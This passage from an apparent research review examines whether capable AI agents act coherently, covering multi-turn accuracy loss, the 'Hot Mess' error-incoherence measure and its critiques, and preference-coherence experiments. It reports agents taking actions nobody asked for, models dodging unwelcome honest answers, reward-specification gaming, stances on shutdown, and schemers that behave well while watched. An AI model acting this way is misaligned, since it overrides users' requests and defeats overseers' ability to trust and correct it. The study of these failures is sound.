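Missing information may explain some of the loss, but it can't explain all of it. Guessing from incomplete information is arguably not incoherent, since a person who heard half the snowball problem might guess too, and *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) stresses that a model has to keep inferring what the user wants as the conversation moves on. But when the simulated user restated every piece in a final message, GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks rose only from 59% to 77%, well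 below the 93% it reached with the complete instruction. By then it had all the information it needed, but the conversation also contained its earlier mistakes. The measured drop may be too small, since Laban and colleagues explain in the 2026 conference version that they credited a model with its best answer at any point in the conversation.

Newer models show the same weakness, though somewhat more mildly. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found a 33% drop in accuracy, though some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming. The improvement in programming fits the idea that coherence rises where training rewards it. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found a similar loss on questions requiring several linked facts, whether or not models could look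 up documents. The highest-scoring models were not necessarily the most robust.

*Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the weakness is not a fixed property of language models. The researchers trained a model to keep a short running summary instead of rereading the whole conversation. They trained it only on school arithmetic problems split into pieces, but it also improved on harder mathematics and on questions about long documents. This is some evidence that a habit learned on one kind of task can carry over to another.

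*MIRAGE* (2026) tested whether models could still use evidence from earlier in a long conversation. GPT-5 kept 94% of the answers it had got right at the start. It scored 3.4% on the paper's measure of degradation, compared with 43% for the open model Qwen3-VL-30B, 74% for the smaller 8B version and 98% for the 4B version. A strong model can therefore still use earlier evidence in a long conversation, but it seems to have more difficulty giving up an answer it has already committed to.

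### Is the prompt-bound charge still fair?

An agent must respond to its prompt to be useful. If a customer asks for a refund to a gift card instead of a credit card, the agent should act differently. In Sierra's banking test, the strongest agents searched the documents again when a customer brought up something new, such as a medical emergency. Weaker agents searched once and kept to their original plan, which made them worse at the job.

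Agents also do not always wait to be told what to do. Many of the models in Sierra's tests completed the right actions and then added others without permission, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer needed only a replacement card. The best agents recognized what the customer had asked for and did no more. Such unrequested actions show a narrow kind of initiative. They are little evidence of whether an agent could run a business without prompting, but they do suggest that agents are not simply passive.

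Agents can fairly be called incoherent when their results depend on details that should not matter. This criticism has weakened across model generations, though unevenly. Strong models usually handle a paraphrase well when the task is well defined. They are less reliable on open-ended tasks where a paraphrase can lead them to take a different approach, and much less reliable when the same information is split across a different number of messages. The drop from 39% to 33% is slow progress for a new generation of models, and it is the result here that best supports the view that incoherence is lasting. It may also matter outside chat, because an agent working alone receives information in pieces, one tool result at a time, and has to revise its earlier conclusions.

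## Do the errors of more capable models become more random or more systematic?

Developers can make an agent fail less often without changing what its remaining failures look like. Some failures repeat, as when a shopkeeping agent gives a discount to every customer who asks. Others happen in one attempt out of twenty and take a different form each time. An agent with a wrong goal would mostly produce repeated failures, because it would act on the same goal in every attempt. The mix of failures in capable models is therefore a clue to how likely they are to pursue a harmful goal steadily. Hägele and colleagues reported the main experiments on this mix in *The Hot Mess of AI*.

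### Measuring the make-up of errors

Their measure is error-incoherence, the share of total error (squared bias plus variance) that comes from variance. Suppose two models take a test of 100 four-option questions many times. Model A gets the same 40 questions wrong on every attempt and always picks the same wrong option. Model B gets each question right in 90% of attempts and spreads its mistakes evenly over the three wrong options. One way to score them is the Brier score, the squared distance between the answer given and the correct one, under which each wrong answer costs 2 points. The averages per question are then:

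| | Accuracy | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Model B | 90% | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.93 |

Model B makes a quarter as many mistakes and yet scores as almost completely incoherent.

The arithmetic is simpler for a programming task, where the agent's code either passes a test or fails it. If the code passes with probability p, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, which equals p, so it is 0.9 for a test the agent passes nine times in ten and 0.1 for one it passes once in ten. Over many tests, it is the chance that the agent would succeed if it retried a randomly chosen failure. This helps separate bad luck from inability, but it is quite different from what most people mean by incoherence.

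For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mostly used a logarithmic score. The frontier models gave a probability for each option, and the error was the negative logarithm of the probability they gave the correct one. Under this score, the average answer is a geometric mean of the forecasts, and variance measures how far individual forecasts lie from it. The trends were broadly the same with Brier scores.

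### The experiments

The work dates from the summer of 2025. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open models that comes in several sizes. They attempted four kinds of task:

- GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions;
- MMLU, multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, of which the researchers used 5,700;
- SWE-bench Verified, 500 real software problems that an agent has to fix so that the code passes its tests;
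- safety questions, such as whether the model would object to being switched off or accept changes to its goals.

The researchers sampled each task at least 30 times. On GPQA and MMLU, they usually made three attempts with each of ten sets of worked examples in the prompt, so variation in the answers there reflects changes in the prompt as well as random token sampling. The software agent used a simple scaffold with a command line and could exchange up to 250 messages.

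### Longer reasoning, more scattered errors

Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by how many tokens a model spent reasoning about them, and software tasks by how many actions the agent took. The clearest result is that error-incoherence rose as these numbers increased, on all the tasks and for all the frontier models. Bias and variance both grew, but variance grew faster.

Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain the result. One commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* thought the finding was obvious. They argued that models make more mistakes on complex tasks, but that there is no reason to expect models to pursue a consistent wrong goal more often on those tasks.

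To control for difficulty, the researchers split attempts at the same question by whether their reasoning was shorter or longer than the median. Accuracy hardly differed between the two groups, but error-incoherence was much higher in the group with longer reasoning. The result was the same when they split software runs by number of actions.

This comparison controls for differences in difficulty between questions, but the extra scatter could have another cause. A short argument may be able to support only one or two of a question's four options, while a long one could be made for any of them. The extra scatter would then come from the questions and would appear whichever model answered.

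When the researchers raised the reasoning budget, a setting that lets a model think for longer, accuracy on GPQA improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If longer reasoning itself caused error-incoherence, a larger budget should have increased it. Unusually long reasoning may instead be a sign that an attempt has already run into trouble.

Hägele and colleagues did not test a mechanism, but they note that variance usually accumulates over a long run unless something corrects it. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) found a similar pattern in tool-using agents from 11 model families. Successful runs at a task tended to follow a similar path of tool use, whatever the model. When an agent succeeded only some of the time, its failed runs drifted from that path gradually, not because of a single early mistake. When an agent always failed, it took the wrong path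 more consistently. That conclusion depends on treating the differences between runs as pure chance, but it fits the idea that errors accumulate.

A LessWrong post, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, suggests that an agent may lose track of an instruction it read thousands of tokens earlier, never look up a fact it needed, or consider everything relevant and still choose badly. The author expects lost instructions to be the most common failure in long runs and proposes testing for them by repeating the relevant instruction just before the decision. If the failure disappears, the agent had only lost track. The author did not run this test. It would be worth running on the *Hot Mess* data, partly because these faults do not all count as variance. For example, an agent that never checks a supplier's delivery times makes the same mistake in every attempt, so its error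 counts as bias.

### Larger models on easy and hard questions

Size had a less consistent effect. Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reasoned about them, then compared Qwen3 models of different sizes on each group. Larger models were more accurate in every group. Their error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, was also lower on the questions that needed the least reasoning. On the questions that needed the most, it rose with size because variance fell more slowly than bias.

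If squared bias falls from 60 to 15 as a model grows, and variance falls from 40 to 20, total error drops from 100 to 35. Variance has halved, but its share of the error, called error-incoherence, has risen from 40% to 57%. This share also rose on the hardest questions for Gemma 3, Google's family of open models, but not for Meta's Llama 3 on MMLU. In a statistical fit to the Qwen3 results, reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

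The critique on LessWrong called this selective emphasis. For Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five question groups and rose only slightly on the fifth, and the critic thought the rises for Qwen3 looked like noise. The critic first wrote that coherence increased with size in almost every experiment, but softened this after a commenter objected. Sohl-Dickstein replied that two of the three settings showed a robust link between intelligence and scattered errors. But one of these was his small survey of people's impressions and the other used tiny models trained on an artificial problem, while the mixed results came from real language models.

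A later analysis raised a more serious problem with the size results. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, went back to the data for the open models, where each sample is a single letter. With answers of that kind, the logarithmic measure reduces to a simple ratio:

Error-incoherence ≈ (1 − m) / (1 − g)

Here m is the share of attempts that give the model's most common answer, and g is the share that give the correct one. When the most common answer is correct, m equals g and the ratio is 1, no matter how often the model errs. In one of the paper's made-up cases, a model that answers correctly eight times out of nine scores 1.000. A model that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine, and the right one once, scores 0.125.

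The problem carries over to whole tests, because error-incoherence is the total variance across questions divided by the total error. On a ten-question test, a small model might always get four questions wrong in the same way and slip on each of the other six in 20% of attempts. On average, 1.2 of its answers per test differ from its usual answer and 5.2 are wrong, so its error-incoherence is 1.2/5.2, or 0.23. A large model that always gets those four right and slips on each of the other six in 10% of attempts averages 0.6 departures and 0.6 errors, so its error-incoherence is 1. The large model is more accurate and departs from its usual answer half as often, yet its error-incoherence is more than four times as high.

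Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions: how widely the answers spread, how often two attempts disagree, how often an attempt departs from the usual answer, and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. All four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. The same was true on GPQA.

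The two sets of results are compatible. Larger models make fewer random errors, but their systematic errors have fallen so much that random errors can make up a larger share of those that remain. Consistency depends on how often a model makes random errors, not on their share of the total, so on these tests scale does make models more consistent.

This objection applies less to the finding on reasoning length. Models are less accurate on questions they reason about for longer, and lower accuracy tends to reduce error-incoherence, but error-incoherence still rose with reasoning length.

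### A toy optimizer

To study the pursuit of a goal under controlled conditions, Hägele and colleagues trained very small language models to imitate an optimizer. The task resembles guiding a ball to the bottom of a long, narrow bowl. A simple program moves the ball a fixed short distance at each step, always in the steepest downhill direction. The bowl has the formula:

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b)

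Here x is the ball's position in four dimensions, b is the lowest point, and the matrix A sets the shape of the bowl. The researchers recorded 20,000 descents, wrote the positions and moves as strings of digits, and trained models with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to predict the next move. Each model then generated its own descents from 4,096 starting points. End points clustered to one side of the lowest point indicate bias, while end points scattered all around it indicate variance.

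Larger models had less bias and less variance, but bias fell much faster, so their error-incoherence was higher. The researchers concluded that the models learn the correct objective sooner than they learn to pursue it through long sequences of actions. If large models behave the same way, a powerful but imperfect AI would more often fail at the right goal than pursue a wrong one.

The LessWrong critique replied that the small models' bias came from a lack of ability. They stalled partway because they could no longer follow the path, and nothing suggests they were heading somewhere else. A fall in that kind of bias is little evidence of how a capable system with a different goal would behave. Sohl-Dickstein answered that trends in overall error have often held from toy systems to intelligent models, and that he expects measured trends to predict how superintelligent systems will behave better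 than thought experiments do.

His general point is reasonable, but the models in this toy experiment differ from current agents in an important way. They were rewarded for matching each of the program's moves, never for reaching the bottom, whereas outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards reaching the goal. The scatter is also of a different kind, because the models always chose the most likely token and the variation came from their different starting points. The experiment shows that a model can learn where to go before it learns to get there reliably, but not that the same order holds when developers reward it for getting there.

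### Averaging out the scatter

Variance has a well-known remedy, which is to average several attempts. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32, known as ensembles. As theory predicts, variance fell in proportion to one over the size of the ensemble, while bias stayed the same. For an ensemble of size E:

Error-incoherence = (Variance / E) / (Bias² + Variance / E)

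If a model has a squared bias of 0.1 and a variance of 0.3, its error-incoherence is 75%. Averaging four attempts lowers it to 43%, and averaging 32 lowers it to 9%. With 32 attempts, total error falls from 0.4 to 0.11, and averaging more attempts cannot bring it below 0.1.

Agents often can't use this remedy for a whole job. An agent running a shop, for example, can't repeat the same month 32 times and average the results, because the orders have gone out and the money is spent. It can still generate several candidate actions before a step and choose among them by vote.

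The ensembling result weakens the case that high error-incoherence is a sign of lasting incoherence. Repetition removes variance but not bias, so a model whose errors are mostly variance is easier to make reliable when its attempts can be compared before anything irreversible happens. *Capable but Unreliable* similarly concludes that efforts to keep an agent on the usual successful path help most on tasks it already completes sometimes.

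### Newer models

The *Hot Mess* experiments used models that are now well behind the frontier. Graham and colleagues also used their own method to test 16 chat models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. They worried that variation alone is a poor sign of incoherence, because a question may be ambiguous, or the model may be indifferent between the answers and have to pick one anyway. Hägele and colleagues give an example, chosen for its high variance, in which Sonnet 4 switches between two options on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected, but a model with no view on the matter would do the same.

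Graham and colleagues therefore wrote 175 short questions with high stakes or clear answers. One asks whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. Another asks what the model would do if it found a way to copy itself beyond its developers' control. Each model answered every question 20 times in its own words, and Claude Opus 4.8 sorted the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. The researchers then calculated the entropy of the split:

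H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of answers in position k. Raising e to the power H gives an effective number of positions, which is 1 if all the answers agree, about 1.2 if one of the 20 differs, and 2 if they split evenly between two positions. The chat models averaged 1.06. Depending on the model, all 20 answers took the same position on between 71% and 94% of the questions.

This is good evidence that recent models seldom contradict themselves on important, clear questions. Graham and colleagues caution that a good score does not prove a model is coherent, and that commercial models may have an advantage because the questions resemble what their developers train for. The models also answered without tools and with little or no reasoning, so the test did not cover the long runs in which Hägele and colleagues found the most scatter.

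Models deliberately trained to misbehave, which safety researchers use as stand-ins for misaligned AI, did much worse on the same test. One of them, trained to write insecure code, gave five incompatible identities across 20 answers when Graham and colleagues asked who it was. The narrow training is a likelier cause of this inconsistency than misalignment itself. Models trained only on politically slanted answers about economics also became less consistent, but mixing in an equal amount of ordinary data restored their original consistency. The researchers ran only a few trials of this kind, and two of the least consistent models had also become worse at arithmetic, so incompetence may explain some of the contradictions.

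Evidence on recent agents is mixed. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) ran Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT 5 three times on each software problem. Gemini's results varied the least from run to run. But all three models had similar blind spots and tended to follow surface cues in the problem description. Such blind spots are systematic errors, and checking one model's work with another company's model may not expose them.

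*GuardianAgentBench* (2026) sorted agents' failures by type. In strong models such as GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, 52% to 57% of failures came from leaving out a necessary tool call, compared with 36% to 40% in the weaker DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max, which more often chose the wrong tool or repeated a call. The stronger models' failures were more alike in type, which suggests a systematic fault. But an agent could leave out a different call on each attempt, and the benchmark did not count failures across repeated attempts.

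### Are scattered errors safer?

The sharpest dispute is about what error-incoherence implies for safety. The LessWrong critic imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, whose errors are tiny even though its error-incoherence is practically 1. The critic saw no reason to rule out such a model pursuing goals against people's interests. By this measure, a broken model that always gives the same output would count as perfectly coherent.

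Sohl-Dickstein accepted the point about the broken model but still thought the scattered model would be much better to face, because any unintended goal it pursued would not be consistent across copies or over time. The experiments support the claim about copies, at least for the tasks he tested. They don't establish the claim about time, because they compare the outcomes of separate attempts and don't track an agent's aim within a single attempt.

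A commenter on the critique offered a better argument for the measure. A system that plans well but has the wrong objective should fail consistently, because it can pursue that objective effectively and gains little from acting at random. Researchers have seen this in a video game, where an agent trained to collect a coin learned to run to the right instead. If capable models' errors are mostly random, that is some evidence that the models don't combine strong planning with a wrong goal.

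Another commenter pointed out an exception. In many games the best strategy is to randomize, as a poker player does when deciding whether to bluff, so a highly skilled player's moves would vary from game to game. This matters little for GPQA, where each question has one right answer, but it would matter for an agent that negotiates or competes.

The critic also objected that the paper assumes away deceptive schemers, systems that behave well during tests so they can pursue other goals later. Sohl-Dickstein replied that such a system would consistently achieve an outcome nobody intended, so its failures would count as bias. That classification is right, but a schemer would have good reason to answer science questions correctly while researchers were watching, and its bias would appear only once it stopped pretending. Scattered errors on a benchmark are therefore weak evidence against deception.

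Sohl-Dickstein apologized for the blog post that accompanied the paper, which he said was put together much more hastily than the paper. The original post had the heading "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence". In the revised post, Hägele and colleagues write instead that scale does not imply that errors will be more coherent. They describe their results as "a piece of evidence" that future failures may resemble industrial accidents, and call the finding on long tasks their most robust. They also added the limitation that measuring bias requires a well-defined right answer, so the method reveals little about open-ended or hidden goals.

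The paper itself identifies a situation in which systematic error would come to dominate. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts:

Bias = Bias(mesa) + Bias(spec)

Bias(mesa) is the gap between what a model does on average and what its training rewarded. Bias(spec) is the gap between what the training rewarded and what the developers wanted. More capable models should have less variance and less Bias(mesa), because both are failures to do what training rewarded. Greater capability does not reduce Bias(spec). If developers want a shopkeeping agent to make a profit but reward it for customer ratings, a weak agent will lose money in many different ways, while an excellent one will consistently give away stock to raise its ratings.

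The researchers believe their tasks had no meaningful gap of this kind, since a science question has a correct answer and a program either passes its tests or does not. Many jobs that companies want agents to do are harder to score, and in those jobs the errors of more capable models could become more systematic even if every trend in the *Hot Mess* experiments continues.

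## Do more capable models have more coherent preferences?

Preference coherence, meaning one stable ranking of outcomes, must be tested separately because an agent can be accurate and reliable without preferring anything in particular. Researchers usually ask a model to choose between many pairs of outcomes and check whether its answers contradict one another. In 2025, one large study of this kind found that more capable models contradicted themselves less. Researchers have since argued over whether such tests detect values or only a consistent way of answering questions.

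### Turning choices into a scale

For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty or an asteroid strike. They gave a model forced choices, showing it two outcomes at a time, asking which it would prefer and accepting only "A" or "B" as an answer. They generally asked each question ten times and swapped the order of the options, so each pair produced a probability instead of a single answer. Because 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, a program selected the pairs that would be most informative.

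The researchers then fitted a random-utility model, which assumes that the value of an outcome varies somewhat each time the question comes up. In their version, the value of outcome x follows a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), which gives:

P(x chosen over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

The function Φ converts the gap between two outcomes into a probability, which is 50% for a gap of 0, 84% for a gap of 1 and 98% for a gap of 2. If a kayak has a mean of 1, a horse has a mean of 0 and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the kayak 84% of the time. The researchers fit the means and variances to the model's answers, then check the result on pairs they held back. A model that nearly always chose the kayak over the horse, the horse over a parrot and the parrot over the kayak would fit badly, because the kayak's mean can't be both higher and lower than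 the parrot's.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, prove that ordinary token sampling is already a random-utility model, in which the scores the language model gives to "A" and "B" are the utilities. This is true of any scores, however senseless, so fitting such a model well to a single question would not show that the preferences are coherent. Coherence requires an outcome's utility to stay the same when it appears in a different pair.

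### What improved with capability

Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 open and 5 proprietary models, up to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and measured capability by MMLU score.

Transitive preferences contain no cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The researchers sampled outcomes in sets of three and estimated how often a model's choices among them formed a cycle. For the largest models, the estimate was below 1%, compared with 25% for choices made by coin toss.

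Completeness, which allows exact indifference but no gaps in the ranking, is harder to test. Mazeika and colleagues used decisiveness as a proxy, and larger models more often chose the same outcome whichever way the question was put. The proxy is weak because an agent that is indifferent between two identical kayaks has complete preferences but will look indecisive. A forced choice also prevents an agent from showing that it cannot compare a carbon tax with a horse. Adding a dollar to one option, as with the $500 profit and the customer's goodwill, would be a better test.

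Expected-utility consistency means valuing a gamble at the average of its outcomes' values, weighted by their probabilities. If a model values $100 at 6 and getting nothing at 0, it should value an even chance of each at 3. The average gap between the value a model gave a gamble and the value it should have given was smaller in more capable models. This was also true when models had to work out the probabilities themselves, as when they valued a Democratic victory in 2028 and the victories of individual candidates.

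The fitted scale also predicted held-out choices better in larger models. Mazeika and colleagues then asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This is some evidence that the scale applies beyond choices between two fixed options, although the models still departed from it in a large minority of answers.

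Zhou and Ackerman (2026) reproduced the basic result in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They fitted preference scales for seven newer models in four areas, such as political policies and lives saved in different countries. The scales predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. Qwen3.5 9B, a small model, scored 93.6%, which leaves little room for larger models to do better on this measure.

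### A neutral option changes the answer

Some of the preferences reported in *Utility Engineering* were disturbing. GPT-4o appeared willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about Zhou and Ackerman's experiments, reports similar inequalities in newer models. They valued people from sub-Saharan Africa far above Western Europeans, and atheists and Muslims far above Christians.

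Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that models ranked lives in different countries unequally because they were forced to choose. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on two rating scales. It ranked the countries unequally on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but chose "no preference" for every pair on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint.

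This shows that the ranking depends on the format, but not that GPT-4o's preferences are incoherent, since valuing all lives equally is a coherent position. It is hard to say which format comes closer to the truth. A forced choice may turn a trivial leaning into a ranking, but the midpoint may make it easy for the model to give the answer its developers trained it to give. Mazeika and colleagues had noted that the same model might deny any such preference if asked outright.

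A trivial leaning may seem too small to explain an exchange rate of ten to one, but the method can magnify it. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the value of saving N lives in each country:

U(N) = a × ln N + b

Suppose two countries have the same a and their values of b differ by 0.46. If a is 1, about 1.6 lives in one country are worth one life in the other. If a is 0.2, the rate is ten to one. A mild preference between countries will therefore look extreme if a model's answers barely respond to the number of lives. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings and did not estimate exchange rates, so their experiment cannot show whether this happened.

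They also found that, across five models, reversing the order of survey answers or asking for a number instead of the full answer often shifted responses by more than the typical difference between people in different countries. When models compared job applicants' cover letters written in contrasting cultural styles, asking for reasons first significantly changed the ratings on three of six cultural dimensions. So did telling the model it was a career coach or a job applicant instead of a hiring manager.

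Mazeika and colleagues also ran robustness checks, and found that the preference rankings of GPT-4o and its smaller version stayed similar across seven languages, with typing errors, with different labels for the options, and when the question followed a long stretch of software code. But these checks all used forced choices. The two sets of results are consistent if a model's ranking stays stable when the wording changes within one format, but not when the format allows a different kind of answer.

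Researchers disagree about what counts as a contradiction. Some models choose "A" whichever outcome it stands for. Mazeika and colleagues treat this as a way of expressing indifference and average it out, which makes the fitted scale more accurate. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, count the resulting cycles as incoherent whatever their cause. Averaging is reasonable for studying what a model values, but the second approach is more relevant to someone relying on an agent that sees each pair only once, because the agent's decision will depend on which option came first.

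### Choices with a budget

Economists have an older test that uses purchases instead of stated preferences. They give a chooser a budget, vary the prices and look for purchases that contradict each other. Suppose a shopkeeping agent has $10 each week. In the first week cola costs $1 and crisps $2, and it buys 2 colas and 4 bags of crisps. In the second week the prices are reversed, and it buys 4 colas and 2 bags of crisps. Each week it spent the full $10 when the other week's basket would have cost only $8, so no stable ranking in which more is better can explain both purchases. On the standard measure, a perfectly consistent chooser scores 1 and this agent scores 0.8, because its budgets would have to shrink to 80% of their size for the contradiction to disappear.

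Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave GPT-3.5 budget tasks involving risk, time, sharing with others and food. Its average consistency scores exceeded 0.997 in all four, higher than those of human subjects. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that these tasks had only two goods and relatively few budgets, which gave the model fewer chances to contradict itself. It also cites a 2025 experiment in which giving a model a role, such as biotechnology expert, made its choices substantially less consistent. Chen and colleagues also found that the scores depended on how they worded the choice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that results in this research vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject.

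GPT-3.5 already had a close to perfect score on this test, so the test reveals little about whether capability improves coherence. A more recent experiment by Buchanan and Foster better shows where consistency fails. They had twelve models choose between investments with different returns and risks. The models ranked the investments almost perfectly consistently and avoided any that were worse in both respects. But moving an investment to a different place in the list, or adding a third that was plainly worse, could change how strongly a model favored it. These changes affected the final choice only when two options were nearly equal.

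### Choosing a task and then doing it

None of these choices had consequences for the model. Wang and colleagues tried to fix this by making 20 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4, carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, a model picked which of two questions to answer and then answered it. In another, it picked one of two professional assignments and began work. The researchers cut it off after 300 tokens but didn't tell it beforehand that they would.

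The models tended to choose the shorter version of a task more often when the task was dull, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, and this difference grew with capability. They also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. Wang and colleagues doubt that developers intended these preferences, since customers want software to do dull work and tell them the truth.

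More capable models had fewer cycles in their choices between questions, with a correlation of −0.67. Without six models that strongly favored one position, the correlation weakened to −0.60, and the rank correlation could have been due to chance. For professional assignments, the same exclusion left a correlation of −0.25 among 13 models, which is compatible with no trend. Much of the apparent gain in coherence on that test may therefore come from weak models that keep picking the same letter.

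*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) found much less coherence when models were offered a trade-off. A model could choose 1, 2 or 3 points, but choosing 3 also brought a penalty, such as shutdown, deletion or more human oversight, with a severity from 0 to 10. In one version, choosing 2 brought free time. A coherent agent that disliked shutdown would take the 3 points when the penalty was mild and give them up when it was severe. Among 48 combinations of model and consequence, 26 showed no detectable trade-off and only four or five showed a coherent one.

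The low figure partly reflects the instructions, which told models to maximize their points. A model that always took 3 points would show no trade-off, but it would be doing what it was told. The unstable switching in many other combinations is better evidence of incoherence, and suggests that models don't give their own shutdown a consistent weight.

### Do preferences affect the work?

Much of the worry about misaligned AI assumes that a model's preferences would affect what it does when nobody is asking about them. For example, a model might deliberately do worse on work that serves a cause it dislikes.

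In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute tested whether models' preferences are consistent. Five unnamed frontier models compared 72 donation recipients in pairs and separately ranked half of the recipients in a single list. The two rankings agreed closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92. When a simulated user later asked where to donate, the models' advice followed their preferences almost exactly. The models also refused more often to give advice when the choice involved recipients they liked less.

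The link between the models' preferences and their behavior nearly disappeared when they were given tasks to complete. Slama and colleagues gave them reading questions and told them that correct answers would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one did slightly worse, and two showed no clear difference. Even in the model with the strongest link, accuracy rose only from 88.9% to 89.5%. On longer tasks with tools, no model showed an effect, though there were too few runs to detect a small one.

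Zhou and Ackerman's experiment gives stronger evidence because the quality of the work had more room to vary. They asked models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. Other language models judged the entries without seeing the promise. Entries written for an outcome the model ranked highly beat those written for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Urging the model to do well raised the win rate to 76.8%, so the models could have written better entries and the judges could detect the difference.

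Entries did worse when the prize would fund something harmful, winning only 40.5% of the time against entries with no sponsor. Something like a value did affect the work here, but Zhou and Ackerman had picked causes that developers had probably trained models to reject. A trained reaction to harmful requests explains this result at least as well as a goal the model pursues across situations.

### Can a model describe its own priorities?

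*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studied decisions with a clearer structure. A model read a patient's details, estimated the probability of an illness, and separately decided whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. The right decision depends on how bad each mistake is relative to the other. If missing the illness is five times as bad as a false alarm and the illness has a 20% probability, ruling it out has an expected loss of 0.2 × 5 = 1 and diagnosing it has an expected loss of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the model should diagnose it rather than rule it out.

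The researchers asked each model what costs it would use, then calculated the costs that best explained its actual decisions. The table gives the percentage of decisions that each set of costs explains. For the last column, the prompt also included the model's earlier estimate of the probability.

| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted costs, with its estimate in the prompt |
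|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% | 87% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 73% | 95% |

The researchers chose the fitted costs to match the decisions, which gives those costs an unfair advantage over the models' descriptions of their own priorities. Some models also deferred almost every time, which makes it easy to be consistent. Still, the descriptions poorly predicted what the models did.

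Reminding a model of its own estimate made its decisions much more consistent (last column), which is good news for anyone building a scaffold. But the reminder also made models less willing to defer. Their decisions were fairly coherent under each prompt, but the costs that best explained them differed between prompts. Telling the models which costs to use usually moved their decisions in the right direction, though sometimes too far or not far enough, and sometimes it moved them the wrong way.

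### Coherent answers, values or goals?

Some of the gap between what models say and what they do may come from how they are tested. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found that letting models answer neutrally when stating abstract values made those statements match their forced choices in concrete situations much better, because it filtered out weak preferences. But when models could answer neutrally in the concrete situations, many answered "depends" or "equal preference" so often that the correlation fell to about zero or below. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* adds that broad personality questions predict specific actions poorly even in humans, so a mismatch need not mean that a model lacks coherence, and questions about the specific action being tested are fairer.

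That objection is weaker against experiments that match the two closely. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers about payoffs to predict their choices in the last round of economic games, when there was no future round to plan for. The predictions were still inaccurate, most consistently about how much money the model would take for itself. Zhou and Ackerman likewise offered models the same outcomes the models had just ranked.

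Strong evidence shows that capable models give coherent answers when the format stays fixed, and fairly good evidence shows that this coherence rose with capability until models neared the maximum score on simple tests. The evidence only partly supports the claim that their values are stable across contexts. Their rankings carry over to other languages and to donation advice, but can change when the prompt includes a neutral option, a role or an extra number. Little evidence so far suggests that these preferences act as goals that make a model work harder for one outcome than another.

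These results partly support the closing-gap view, since the preference cycles that a money pump exploits have become rare in the models' simple choices. But they are less reassuring than they may sound, because many of the experiments allowed little or no reasoning before the answer and looked for goals that models had picked up in training. An agent usually gets its goal from its instructions, and Zhou and Ackerman's models worked noticeably harder when instructed to.

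## Which features of the architecture cause incoherence, and does engineering remove them?

Supporters of the lasting-incoherence view often blame the design of language models. A model picks tokens at random, one at a time, takes in only a limited amount of text, learns nothing between sessions and has to build on its own earlier mistakes. If these features cause incoherence, it could last as long as the architecture does. But developers may be able to use the scaffold to work around a feature, or train a model to cope with it, without changing the architecture.

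### Random sampling

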